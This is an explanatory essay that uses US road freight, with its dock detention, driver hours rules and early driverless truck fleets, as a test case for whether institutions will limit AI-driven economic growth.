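# Will human institutions limit the economic effect of capable AI agents? Freight as a test case

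## What is the dispute about, and which ideas does it need?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Most expect AI to keep improving. They disagree more about the other things production needs, such as buildings, roads, permits, contracts, working hours, and people's consent to the change. If AI does one part of a job very well and the other parts stay the same, output may rise a lot, rise a lot but late, or hardly rise at all. Road freight is a useful test case because its parts are easy to see and because software has begun to take over driving, which most people think of as the whole job.

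### One load from Dallas to Houston

In July 2026 Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a division of the truck maker Volvo Group, started a self-driving freight route of about 239 miles between Dallas and Houston, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions Starts Autonomous Route in Texas* (2026). The trucks carry new audio-visual equipment and old equipment for recycling. A safety driver still rides along, but the company plans to run without one on certain US highways by the first quarter of 2027. Another developer, Aurora Innovation, had logged 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026).

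Transport Topics' *Detention Data Drives Shift From Delay to Decision* splits a truck's stop at a warehouse into four phases: getting from the gate to the dock, waiting for loading to start, loading, and getting back out of the gate. Software that drives the truck on the interstate shortens none of them. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking lists five common causes of long waits (scheduling, too few docks or parking places, too few staff, late production, and late drivers), and only the last involves the driver. A truck that leaves one site late may also arrive late at the next and have to wait there too, according to ATRI's *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024).

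The same question arises wherever AI takes over only part of the work. Will the remaining parts cap the growth AI can bring, delay it, or do neither?

### The basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools or machines. For example, a freight company might tell an agent to get a load into a warehouse before noon. The agent would read the shipping papers, check where the truck is, log in to the warehouse's booking page, ask for an earlier slot, and warn the dispatcher if there is none. A system that drives the truck is also an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about opening times is not.

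Whether the agent gets its slot depends on the warehouse's receiving hours, which are an institution, meaning a rule, organisation, contract or custom that governs how people work together. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) lists others, including reputation, norms of communication, laws, licensing rules and the informal understandings between firms that deal with each other for years. He adds that institutions tend to exist because they once suited the technology and society around them. Receiving hours of seven to three suit a day crew and human drivers, but they are less suited to a truck that could arrive at two in the morning.

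A truck needs both a loading dock and set hours for using it. Both are complements, meaning inputs that another input needs in order to be useful. The dock is a physical structure, while its hours are an institution. This difference affects the remedy, because a firm can build more docks but has to negotiate over hours.

Throughput is the amount of freight moved in a given time, and the bottleneck is whichever input or step currently limits it. A warehouse with one dock, open twelve hours a day, can handle six trailers a day if each needs two hours. If self-driving trucks bring twenty, it still handles six. Keeping the dock open round the clock raises the figure to twelve, at which point the limit may shift to the forklift crew or the supply of goods. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones made the general point that growth is constrained by "what's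 essential and yet hard to improve".

Economists who study automation analyze tasks rather than jobs. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples of tasks, and treat each contract review as an instance. AI can then spread through a task one instance at a time. Long-haul driving is a task, and one run to Houston is an instance of it. A trucker's job also includes checking the load, handling the paperwork and talking to the guard at the gate.

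To automate a task, for Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, is to switch it from labour to capital. Firms switch when the machine gives more output per dollar than the worker does:

$$\frac{\psi_k}{r} \ge \frac{\psi_\ell}{w}$$

Here $\psi_k$ is what one unit of capital produces at the task, $r$ is the cost of renting that unit, and $\psi_\ell$ and $w$ are the output and wage of one unit of labour. When a firm is just willing to switch, the two methods cost the same, so the switch alone saves nothing. For example, a driverless truck that costs exactly as much per mile as a truck with a driver adds nothing to output on its first day. The gain comes afterwards, because machines usually improve faster than people do.

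A cost share is the fraction of total spending or income that goes to one input or task. If 300 dollars of a 1,000-dollar freight bill pays for the driver, free driving saves the customer at most 300 dollars, provided the rest of the bill stays the same. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Software takes about 2 percent of US spending, so even free software in any quantity would give a real but limited boost. Cost shares also change over time. Jones pointed out in his talk that the share of GDP going to computers fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years, although computers spread everywhere, because their price fell faster than their number rose. Today's share is therefore an uncertain guide to a technology's economic importance in twenty years.

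Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Suppose a depot with ten workers and five trucks moves 100 loads a week. If better planning lets the same people and trucks move 110, TFP rises by 10 percent. If the depot instead doubles its staff and fleet and moves 200, output doubles but TFP does not change. Waiting at docks lowers TFP because the truck and driver still count as inputs while they are idle.

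The last distinction, between a level effect and a growth effect, causes more confusion than all the others. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. Suppose a reform lifts output by 20 percent once everyone has adopted it, and adoption takes ten years. An economy that used to grow at 2 percent a year will grow at about 3.9 percent for that decade and then return to 2 percent, but it will stay 20 percent larger than it would have been without the reform. Someone who looked only at those ten years could easily mistake the level effect for a growth effect. Even research can have only a level effect. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate.

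### The growth arithmetic

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none moved the economy far from that trend for long.

Growth rates are hard to picture, and small differences between them compound into large differences in income. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first deciding how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the growth rate this implies. If income multiplies by $M$ over $T$ years, the annual rate is $g = M^{1/T} - 1$. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

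| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times | 2.6 |

The last row is a common threshold for what economists call explosive growth. The 4.7 percent growth in the second row would be more than double the historical rate, though it can sound disappointing. A slow start makes any target harder to reach. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires about 6.1 percent growth in each of the remaining ten years.

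These figures are for income per person. Many forecasts are for total GDP, which also grows with the population, so a forecast of 2.5 percent GDP growth is closer to the old trend than it looks.

### The two camps

One camp expects economic growth to stay in single digits, at least for the next decade or so, because some of the inputs that production needs improve slowly. Moll and Imas, who belong to this camp, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI but still consider about 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline than 10 percent. Others in the camp expect AI to do little more than keep growth on its 2 percent trend.

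The other camp expects growth of 10 percent a year or more once AI and robots do most work. Many of its members work at AI companies, and some are growth economists whose models produce such rates. People in this camp differ by decades over when AI and robots will do most work, and a few see a real chance that this will never happen.

Jones told an audience in 2025 that his career's work inclines him towards the pessimists. He also said he finds the case for a break with the past persuasive over the next 25 years, though not over the next five.

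In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI industry and policy experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and to say how likely each scenario was. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about what capable AI does to an economy, rather than how capable AI will be. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups, so the dispute is not mainly between economists and technologists. The survey closed in February 2026, and its respondents' views on capability have probably dated quickly. The finding about economic effects should last longer, because it concerns what people expect at a given level of capability.

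Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to weak links, which are essential tasks whose low output limits total output however much the other tasks improve. Economists consider weak links a serious constraint, which fits both the survey result and the case of the truck at the dock.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue that institutions will hold AI back may mean that institutions will slow its adoption, reduce the economic gain it eventually brings, or permanently keep the growth rate down. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

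Slower adoption means the gain arrives late. The Houston warehouse, for example, does open its gates at night, but only after twelve years of argument over shifts. Bryan argues that the benefits of agents will lag behind what they can do, perhaps by many years, because their best uses require changes in slow-moving institutions. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects the same of government and government-subsidised sectors, which already make up a large part of GDP. Delay alone can determine whether annual growth reaches double digits. Suppose AI eventually makes people four times as rich. Growth averages about 15 percent a year if that takes ten years, but 4.7 percent if the same fourfold gain takes thirty.

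A smaller final gain means that some institution permanently holds output below what the technology would allow. A law might always require a person in every truck cab, or customers might prefer people. Jones observes that chess played by humans has never been more popular, even though a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen. Such a loss can be very large without changing the growth rate. If institutions waste half of an economy's potential output every year, its output still doubles whenever its potential doubles.

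The claim that institutions permanently hold down the growth rate requires a much stronger assumption, that some essential task improves slowly and nobody ever manages to automate it or do without it. If crews must unload every trailer by hand and get 1 percent faster each year, a busy dock's throughput grows by 1 percent a year however good the trucks become. In Jones and Tonetti's model, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited, but in the version where AI breaks with past patterns, growth eventually explodes once the last weak links have been automated. A slow task therefore holds growth down for as long as it stays slow and essential, and today's queues do not show that it will stay that way forever.

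Experts mix these claims too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the Karger survey, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting modest growth. Some cited the decades that passed before electrification and personal computers raised productivity, which is an argument about slow adoption. Others doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has, which is a claim about the growth rate. Others held that shortages of energy, chips and data centres cap growth, partly because power plants and data centres take many years to build. Long construction times delay growth, but they cap it only if builders can never catch up with demand.

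Moll and Imas make a more careful claim, limited to the next 10 to 15 years, and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. A reader could therefore accept everything they say about the 2030s and still expect explosive growth in 2060.

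## What limits how much freight a truck can move?

A freight truck stands still for most of the year. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) reports that the average truck pulling a dry van (a plain enclosed trailer) covered 87,280 miles in 2023, and that trucks averaged 40.2 mph while moving. That works out to about 2,170 hours of driving, or a quarter of the year. How much more freight better driving could move depends on what happens during the other three quarters and who can change it.

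### Who controls each step

In truckload freight, a truck carries one shipper's goods from one place to another on each trip. The shipper owns the goods, the carrier runs the truck and usually employs the driver, and the receiver takes delivery. A broker may arrange the deal.

The shipper books the load either with a carrier it has a contract with or on the spot market, where the two sides agree a price for a single load. Detention, meaning time at a site beyond the agreed free period, is more common with spot loads. Carriers told ATRI that it happened at 42.5 percent of spot-market stops and 33.8 percent of contract stops. Once the load is booked, the shipper's warehouse sets the pickup slot and the receiver's warehouse sets the delivery slot. A dispatcher at the carrier has to find a truck that can make both.

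The driver has some control over when the truck arrives, though traffic or a delay at the previous customer can make it late. At the site, warehouse staff assign the dock and load the trailer. Someone also has to prepare the bill of lading, the document that names the shipper and receiver and describes the goods, and some cargo needs to be inspected or tied down. The total time the truck spends at the site, including waiting, is called dwell time.

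Once the truck leaves, the driver and carrier choose the route and pace, but governments build the roads and other motorists add traffic. Federal rules determine when the driver must stop for the night, and truck stops, states and customers determine whether there is anywhere to park. At the delivery, the receiver's crew and opening hours again determine how long the truck waits. If there is no new load nearby, the truck runs empty to the next one. Dispatchers and brokers choose that load, but no dispatcher can change the fact that some regions ship out far more freight than they take in.

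### The legal working day

US hours-of-service rules give a driver a window of 14 consecutive hours after coming on duty, which can begin only after at least 10 hours off. The driver may drive for at most 11 hours in that window, according to *Estimates Show Commercial Driver Detention Increases Crash Risks and Costs* (2018), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. A separate cap is usually 70 hours on duty in any eight days. Because the 14 hours are consecutive, an hour spent waiting in a queue generally uses up the window just as an hour of driving does.

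Few drivers seem to reach the 11-hour limit. *Written Testimony of David HC Correll, PhD* (Correll, 2021), given to a US House committee, describes an MIT team's analysis of electronic logs from about 4,000 long-haul drivers at two carriers, in snapshots from 2016 to 2020. The drivers averaged 6.5 hours of driving per working day. Correll concluded that 40 percent of trucking capacity goes unused, and that 18 more minutes of driving a day would make up for the 80,000 drivers the industry said it lacked.

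The 40 percent may be too high. *Are you your trucker's keeper?*, from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, reports 6.5 to 7 hours of driving per *calendar* day from the same research. If that average includes days off, it understates how much drivers drive on the days they work. Drivers also can't legally drive 11 hours every day, because seven such days total 77 hours, which exceeds the 70-hour cap even before any loading. *The No. 1 barrier to truckers' efficient hours utilization*, in the trade magazine Overdrive, recounts a reader's point about these cumulative limits. In the magazine's survey, 84 percent of the readers who answered reported driving more per day worked than the MIT average, but they chose to respond and may not resemble the employees of two sizeable carriers.

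Correll's midweek figures are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that drivers do have unused driving time, though the amount is uncertain. These drivers averaged 6.5 hours a day at the wheel, or slightly more, even from Tuesday to Thursday, when they did most of their driving. When freight prices rose and drivers could earn more per mile, they drove more on Fridays and weekends but no more in the middle of the week. Correll took this as evidence that warehouses' staffing, rather than drivers' willingness, sets the midweek limit.

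### ATRI's estimate of time lost at docks

ATRI's 2024 study has the most detailed numbers on waiting. ATRI is the trucking industry's not-for-profit research body, and its members' customers cause the delays it measures, so its estimates need checking against others. ATRI surveyed 587 drivers and 245 carriers about 2023, as Shchedrina reports in *Truck driver detention costs industry $15 billion in 2023*. Drivers reported detention at 39.3 percent of their stops, with rates of 56.2 percent for refrigerated trailers and 32.6 percent for dry vans.

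Most carriers do not record how long a truck waits as opposed to how long it loads. They do know from satellite tracking or electronic logs how long it stayed. ATRI therefore counted everything beyond two hours as detention, because two hours is when most carriers that charge detention fees start charging. It then took the median dry-van driver, who makes eight stops a week, and assumed 50 working weeks, or 400 stops a year. Sorting those stops by length of delay, and using the midpoint of each range, gives the annual loss:

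| Time beyond the first two hours | Stops a year | Hours counted per stop | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 64 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 2 to 3 hours | 24 | 2.5 | 60 |
| More than 3 hours | 6 | 3.5 | 21 |
| All detained stops | 134 | | 173 |

Nearly half of the lost time comes from just 30 of the 400 stops. ATRI next converted the hours into miles:

$$173 \times 40.2 \approx 6{,}955 \text{ miles}, \qquad \frac{6{,}955}{87{,}280 + 6{,}955} \approx 7.4\%$$

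Without detention, 7.4 percent fewer trucks could carry the same dry-van freight, or each truck could carry about 8 percent more. This would be a one-time gain. Trucks and trailers cost carriers 40.4 cents a mile in 2025, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), so spreading the same payments over the recovered miles would save roughly 3 cents a mile. ATRI put the total time lost to detention across for-hire trucking at 135.9 million hours, excluding carriers that combine several shippers' goods in one trailer, because they suffer little detention.

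ATRI's estimate is conservative in ignoring the first two hours of each stop. At 400 stops a year, up to 800 hours fall inside this free period, and some of that time is also spent waiting. But the estimate is generous in assuming that carriers would turn every recovered hour into normal work. An hour saved at four in the afternoon helps little if the next warehouse opens at six the following morning. It also helps little when freight is scarce, as it was in 2024, when carriers parked trucks and the number of drivers per truck fell to 0.93, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. If only half of the recovered hours became miles, the saving would be 3.8 percent instead of 7.4.

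Waiting has also become less severe. Between 2014 and 2023, the share of stops with any detention fell by 6.5 percentage points. The share with more than two hours of detention roughly halved, falling 11.4 points to 9.9 percent, while the share with shorter detention rose by 4.9 points.

### Do independent figures agree?

In 2018 the inspector general's auditors concluded that no accurate industry-wide data on waiting times existed. Carriers and drivers generally tracked only the time beyond the limit in their contracts. If a driver waits for an hour and then loads for an hour, the lost hour would probably go unrecorded under a contract with a two-hour limit. Earlier official evidence was weaker. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, relied mainly on interviews and acknowledged that its sample of drivers could not be taken to represent the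 industry.

A 2014 study by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety, used electronic records and found detention at about one stop in ten, lasting an average of 1.4 hours beyond the first two. At those rates, ATRI's 400 stops would mean 56 hours of detention a year instead of 173, and a loss of 2.5 percent of mileage instead of 7.4 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the makeup of the federal sample, which covered 29 medium and large carriers and only two small ones over seven months of 2013. It also included companies that haul their own goods and carriers that combine several shippers' loads, both of which wait less often than for-hire truckload carriers. The true loss for a for-hire dry van is therefore probably above 2.5 percent. ATRI's 7.4 percent is a reasonable upper estimate for time beyond two hours, because ATRI assumed a lot about how recovered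 hours would be used.

The official estimate of drivers' lost pay is higher than ATRI's. Using 2013 data and a simulation, the auditors estimated that detention cost truckload drivers $1,281 to $1,534 each per year. ATRI's figure for dry-van drivers in 2023 was $889, after subtracting the detention pay they received from carriers.

Better data on detention has been slow to arrive. In 2015, FMCSA planned a study that would have recorded when trailer doors opened and closed, to separate loading time from waiting time. It cancelled the project when the supplier stopped supporting the technology. FMCSA has since announced another detention study, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute is collecting the data for DOT from what is meant to be a broad sample of carriers.

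### How one delay becomes several

Under the hours-of-service rules, a delay at one warehouse can make a driver miss the appointment at the next. Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m., has a pickup at 7, and must then drive ten hours to make a delivery at 7 the next morning. If loading ends at 9 a.m., the driver can arrive that evening, rest for ten hours nearby and deliver on time. If loading ends at noon, only eight hours of the 14-hour window remain. The driver has to stop at 8 p.m., two hours short of the destination, and cannot start again before 6 a.m. The truck reaches the receiver at 8 a.m., an hour late, and the next free slot may be that afternoon or the day after.

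In ATRI's survey, 57.8 percent of truckload drivers had been late for a pickup or delivery, or had to cancel one, at least once in 2023 because of detention at the previous customer. For 16 percent, this happened more than ten times. About 52 percent ran out of legal hours while at a customer's site, including 15.2 percent who did so more than ten times. Because one incident in a year of 400 stops counts toward the larger percentages, the figures for more than ten incidents better show how many drivers face the problem repeatedly.

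Lost time may also make drivers hurry. The inspector general's auditors estimated that a 15-minute increase in average dwell time raises the expected crash rate by 6.2 percent. ATRI tracked trucks at nine sites and found that detained trucks drove 14.6 percent faster on average than others. They also drove faster on the way to the site that would detain them. ATRI attributes this to drivers knowing which customers are slow, but the roads to those customers may simply be faster.

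### Limits away from the dock

Opening hours come up repeatedly in the evidence. Correll found that warehouses handled trucks much faster if they arrived during the first shift, from about 5 or 6 a.m. to 2 or 3 p.m. This was true of every kind of appointment, including drop-and-hook, where the driver leaves one trailer and takes another. Because the same docks work quickly for a third of the day, Correll called detention a "software" problem of staffing and planning rather than a "hardware" problem. Many sites offered few or no weekend appointments. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *Latest US driver shortage requires long-term solutions*, he reported that some facilities had cut truck visits from between one and two hours to less than one, and credited weekend opening. That was an early reading of the data, and sites that open on weekends may be better run in other ways.

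Trucks lost 1.24 billion hours to congestion in 2024, at a cost of $128.2 billion, according to ATRI estimates reported in *Trucking Congestion Costs Hit $128.2 Billion* (Lockridge, 2026). That is nine times the hours ATRI attributes to detention, but it covers far more trucks. The average cost of nearly $8,000 per truck implies that about 16 million trucks, many of them local trucks that drive little, lost about 77 hours each. The detention estimate covers 873,000 tractor-trailers, which lose about 156 hours each.

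Road capacity also grows slowly. Over the past decade, tractor-trailer mileage on interstates rose nearly 25 percent, while lane mileage rose 4.5 percent. Congestion worsened in 2024, and its total cost dipped only because a freight recession kept trucks off the road. If cheaper trucking brought more freight onto the same lanes, slower traffic would offset some of the gain.

In the industry's ranking of its problems for 2024, which Murray (2025) presented for ATRI, drivers put truck parking first and detention fourth. Carriers put the economy first and had neither parking nor detention in their top four. Drivers told ATRI that half of the sites they visit do not let them park while they wait to load or unload. A driver who runs out of hours at such a site has to find a legal space elsewhere, sometimes in an unsafe place.

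Ports impose the same kind of limits as warehouses. A truck collecting a container depends on the terminal's gate hours, cranes and dockworkers, and often needs an appointment.

Trucks also drive empty for part of the year. Empty miles averaged 16.7 percent of the total in 2024, up from the year before, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. At that rate, a truck that covers 87,280 miles a year drives about 14,600 of them empty, twice the mileage ATRI says it loses to detention. Better matching of trucks to loads could recover some of those miles, but the rest result from where factories, farms and customers are.

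### Which limits depend on a human driver?

| Limit | Size | Without a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Daily driving limit and rest | At most 11 hours of driving, then 10 hours off | Disappears |
| Parking for rest | Drivers' top concern in 2024 | Mostly disappears, though a truck that arrives early still needs somewhere to wait |
| Waiting and loading | 173 hours a year beyond the free period for a dry van, and up to 800 within it | Remains |
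| Receiving hours | Fastest service for about a third of the weekday | Remains, and matters more for a truck that can run all night |
| Congestion | 1.24 billion hours in 2024 | Remains, though trucks could travel more at night |
| Port terminals | Gate hours, cranes and crews | Remains |
| Empty miles | 16.7 percent of miles in 2024 | Remains |

Some lost time has two causes. The three-hour delay in the example above caused a missed appointment only because the driver had to sleep. A truck without a driver would still have lost the three hours but would have arrived that night.

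Of the 8,760 hours in a year, the average dry van drives for about 2,170 and spends up to 970 at docks. The remaining 5,600 or so go mainly to drivers' rest and days off, and to time when the carrier has no load or no driver for the truck. Removing the need for rest could therefore free far more hours than ending detention would. But each extra trip also needs a pickup and a delivery. At today's trip lengths and loading times, a truck spends up to 45 hours at docks for every 100 hours on the road, whether a person or a machine is driving.

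## What changes when no one is driving?

Driverless trucks already carry paid freight in Texas, but too few to show up in any national statistic. Anyone estimating their effect has to rely on evidence from a few small fleets, the developers' plans and arithmetic.

### The fleets in late 2026

Aurora, the Pittsburgh developer, started commercial driverless service in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers to return to the cabs. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company did not plan to take drivers out yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). To avoid this restriction, Aurora bought tractors from another maker, International, and hired Roush Industries to fit them with Aurora's second-generation system. On 29 July Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that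 25 trucks were operating, a handful of them new Internationals. Given Paccar's position, probably fewer than 25 were running with an empty cab.

Urmson expected a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year, but only 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September. That leaves roughly 150 trucks for the last three months, or 50 a month. Roush aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 a year, about 83 a month, by year-end, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora can meet its target only if Roush gets most of the way to that rate early in the quarter.

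Aurora's driverless routes have grown faster than its fleet. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* lists Dallas to Houston, Fort Worth to El Paso and on to Phoenix, and Laredo to Dallas. The largest prospective customer, the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines, plans to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028. That plan is based on a memorandum of understanding signed in April, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), and such a memorandum is usually less binding than a purchase contract.

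Volvo Autonomous Solutions still has a safety driver in its Dallas–Houston trucks. It also works with Waabi, a Toronto developer, and the two companies aim to run trucks all the way to customers' sites.

Kodiak AI, a California developer, began on slower roads. Since December 2024 it has run trucks with empty cabs in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil and gas wells. By the end of September, 37 trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work there, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026).

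Kodiak's first highway route is also Dallas to Houston. *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) describes a plan for five trucks to run daily for IKEA, with nobody in the cab, on 219 miles of Interstate 45. On 1 December Kodiak was still preparing to start before the end of the year. According to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026), Kodiak says its trucks already complete the run from Lancaster, just south of Dallas, to Houston without intervention.

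Kodiak is holding back until it has finished its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can operate safely in a defined setting. Kodiak AI (2026) reported that 84 percent of the claims and evidence were materially complete in February and 93 percent at the end of August. The share reached 99 percent by the end of October. In November the remaining work included safety assessments, checks on the main and backup controls, and documentation. *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery* (Berthiaume, 2026) reports that IKEA ran a four-year pilot before deploying five trucks. That was slow, though later customers may need less persuading.

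If both companies meet their year-end targets, they will have about 250 driverless trucks at work, or one in 12,000 of the roughly 3 million tractor-trailers in the United States. Aurora had logged 440,000 miles by June, about what five average dry vans cover in a year. Kodiak aims to have 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, a goal its chief executive calls aggressive but realistic. That would still be only one tractor-trailer in 600.

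Both companies also depend on investors continuing to fund them. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, though it held nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. Kodiak ended September with $114 million and expected to use up to $44 million in the next three months. At that pace, Kodiak will need new money by about mid-2027.

### Highway terminals or the customer's dock

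Developers fit driverless trucks into deliveries in two main ways. In the terminal-to-terminal model, a local driver takes the loaded trailer from the shipper to a yard beside the highway. A driverless truck hauls it to another yard near the destination, and a second local driver takes it to the receiver. In the direct model, the driverless truck goes from the shipper's dock to the receiver's.

| Limit | Terminal to terminal | Direct to the dock |
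|---|---|---|
| Rest and legal driving hours | Gone from the highway leg; local drivers can finish within a shift | Gone |
| Waiting and loading | Falls on local trucks and drivers | Falls on the driverless truck |
| Receiving hours | The trailer can sit in the yard overnight | A truck that arrives at night must wait or leave its trailer |
| City traffic | Local drivers face most of it | The driverless truck faces it |
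| New burdens | Two more trailer swaps per load, and land for yards | Software must handle streets, gates and a different yard at every site |

Terminals make the driving problem easier and keep the expensive truck away from the dock, but they still leave a good deal of work for human drivers. If the local driver at each end spends an hour going to the customer, two hours there and an hour coming back, each load takes eight hours of drivers' time, however far it travels. One driver taking the load the whole way, at ATRI's average of 40.2 mph and with two hours at each stop, would need 9.4 hours for a 219-mile trip, 14.9 hours for 436 miles and 28.9 hours for 1,000 miles. The terminals save about 15 percent of drivers' time on the shortest trip and 72 percent on the longest. The savings would be larger if local drivers always found a trailer for the trip back.

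This helps explain why Aurora has pushed its routes westward. The run from Fort Worth to Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles, which Aurora told shareholders "far exceeds hours-of-service limitations for a traditional driver", according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. At a steady 60 mph it takes about 17 hours. A lone driver must also rest for ten hours on the way, so a driverless truck arrives ten hours earlier. On the 239 miles from Dallas to Houston a driver needs no overnight rest, so a driverless truck saves almost no time on a single trip. The advantage there is that the truck can turn round and make the trip again.

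Kodiak's IKEA service falls between the two models. The route runs from a distribution center in Baytown, near Houston, to a store in Frisco, north of Dallas. Kodiak plans to open 219 driverless miles of it first, and people will have to drive the rest until the company extends the driverless section.

### What the driver costs

In ATRI's figures for 2024, running a truck cost $2.26 a mile, of which drivers' wages and benefits made up 99.5 cents, or 44 percent. A carrier that replaces the driver with an automated system does not save all of that, because it has to pay for the system. Aurora wants to charge at least 85 cents a mile to carriers that own their trucks and subscribe to its driving system, and more than $2 a mile where it hauls the freight itself and supplies the truck and insurance.

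At 85 cents, the switch saves a carrier about 15 cents a mile, or 6 percent of its costs. In the terminal model, paying the local drivers could use up the savings. This is close to the break-even case in Jones and Tonetti's model.

The larger saving comes from running the truck for more hours. If a driverless truck covered two and a half times as many miles for the same truck and trailer payments, those payments would drop from 40.4 cents a mile to about 16. The real saving would be smaller, because trucks wear out with miles as well as age, but much of the financial case for driverless trucks still depends on how many hours they spend moving.

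### How many loads could one truck carry?

As an illustration, ATRI's dry-van figures of 87,280 miles and 400 stops a year imply 200 loads of about 436 miles each, including any empty miles between loads. At 40.2 mph, each load takes 10.9 hours of driving.

Now let the truck run without rest. If each load takes $d$ hours of driving and $s$ hours at each of two stops, the number of loads in a year of 8,760 hours is

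$$N = \frac{8{,}760}{d + 2s}$$

| Truck | Hours at each stop | Loads a year | Share of the year at stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a driver, as today | 2 | 200 | 9% |
| Never rests | 2 | 590 | 27% |
| Never rests | 1 | 681 | 16% |
| Never rests | 0.5 | 739 | 8% |
| Never rests | 0 | 807 | 0% |

These figures are upper limits. The calculation leaves out repairs, fuelling and bad weather, and treats another load as always available and every dock as open all night. Both two-hour rows also leave out detention.

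Removing the driver's rest nearly triples the loads one truck can carry, which leaves the dock as the main thing to improve. Ending detention would add about 8 percent to a human driver's mileage, while ending all time at stops would add 37 percent to the loads of a truck that needs no rest stops.

Those two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first counts only the time beyond two hours at each stop. A fairer comparison takes one hour off every stop for both trucks. The truck with a driver could then carry at most 31 more loads a year, and the non-stop truck about 92 more. The non-stop truck gains more because it doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest.

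Opening hours could undo much of the gain. Suppose that both docks open for only twelve hours a day and that the truck arrives at random times. Half the time the gate is shut and the truck waits six hours on average, which adds an average of three hours to each stop. The most loads it can carry drops from 590 to 420. Good planning would avoid only some of this waiting, because each trip takes about eleven hours. A truck that finishes loading at nine in the morning arrives at about eight in the evening, after the day crew has gone home.

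Dock capacity also determines whether driverless trucks lead to more freight or just fewer trucks. A carrier could move today's freight with about a third of its trucks and use no more dock time. If it kept all its trucks and tripled its loads, warehouses would have to handle three times as many visits. Carriers can shrink their fleets largely on their own, but to haul more freight they need their customers to change too.

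Aurora said its busiest driverless truck ran nearly 18,000 miles in one month (AllMind, *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). That is more than 80 percent of the roughly 21,500 miles a month that the example's round-the-clock truck with two-hour stops would cover. But this was one truck in its best month, and it probably ran faster than 40 mph. At 60 mph, it would have covered 18,000 miles in 300 hours and stood still for more than half the month.

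Aurora's business plan depends on such use becoming normal. The company expects 200 trucks to earn revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile, that is about 200,000 miles per truck per year, or nearly 17,000 a month. A higher price would lower the mileage needed, but the average truck would still have to come close to the best truck's mileage in 2025.

### Does waiting still matter if nobody is in the cab?

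An hour of waiting costs much less without a driver. At ATRI's 2024 rates, a driver's wages and benefits come to about $40 for each hour on the road. Payments on the truck and trailer, spread over every hour of the year, come to about $4. By this estimate, an hour at the gate costs $44 with a driver, and $4 plus the cost of the self-driving equipment without one. Carriers often pay drivers little or nothing for waiting, so drivers now bear much of the $40 themselves, and that part does not appear in carriers' accounts.

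A driverless truck can also use drop-and-hook. If each swap takes half an hour, the truck can carry about 739 loads a year, which recovers more than two-thirds of the loads it would lose to two-hour stops. Only the trailer has to wait, and it costs far less than a tractor. However, the carrier has to buy more trailers, and the customer needs space to park them and a reason to agree.

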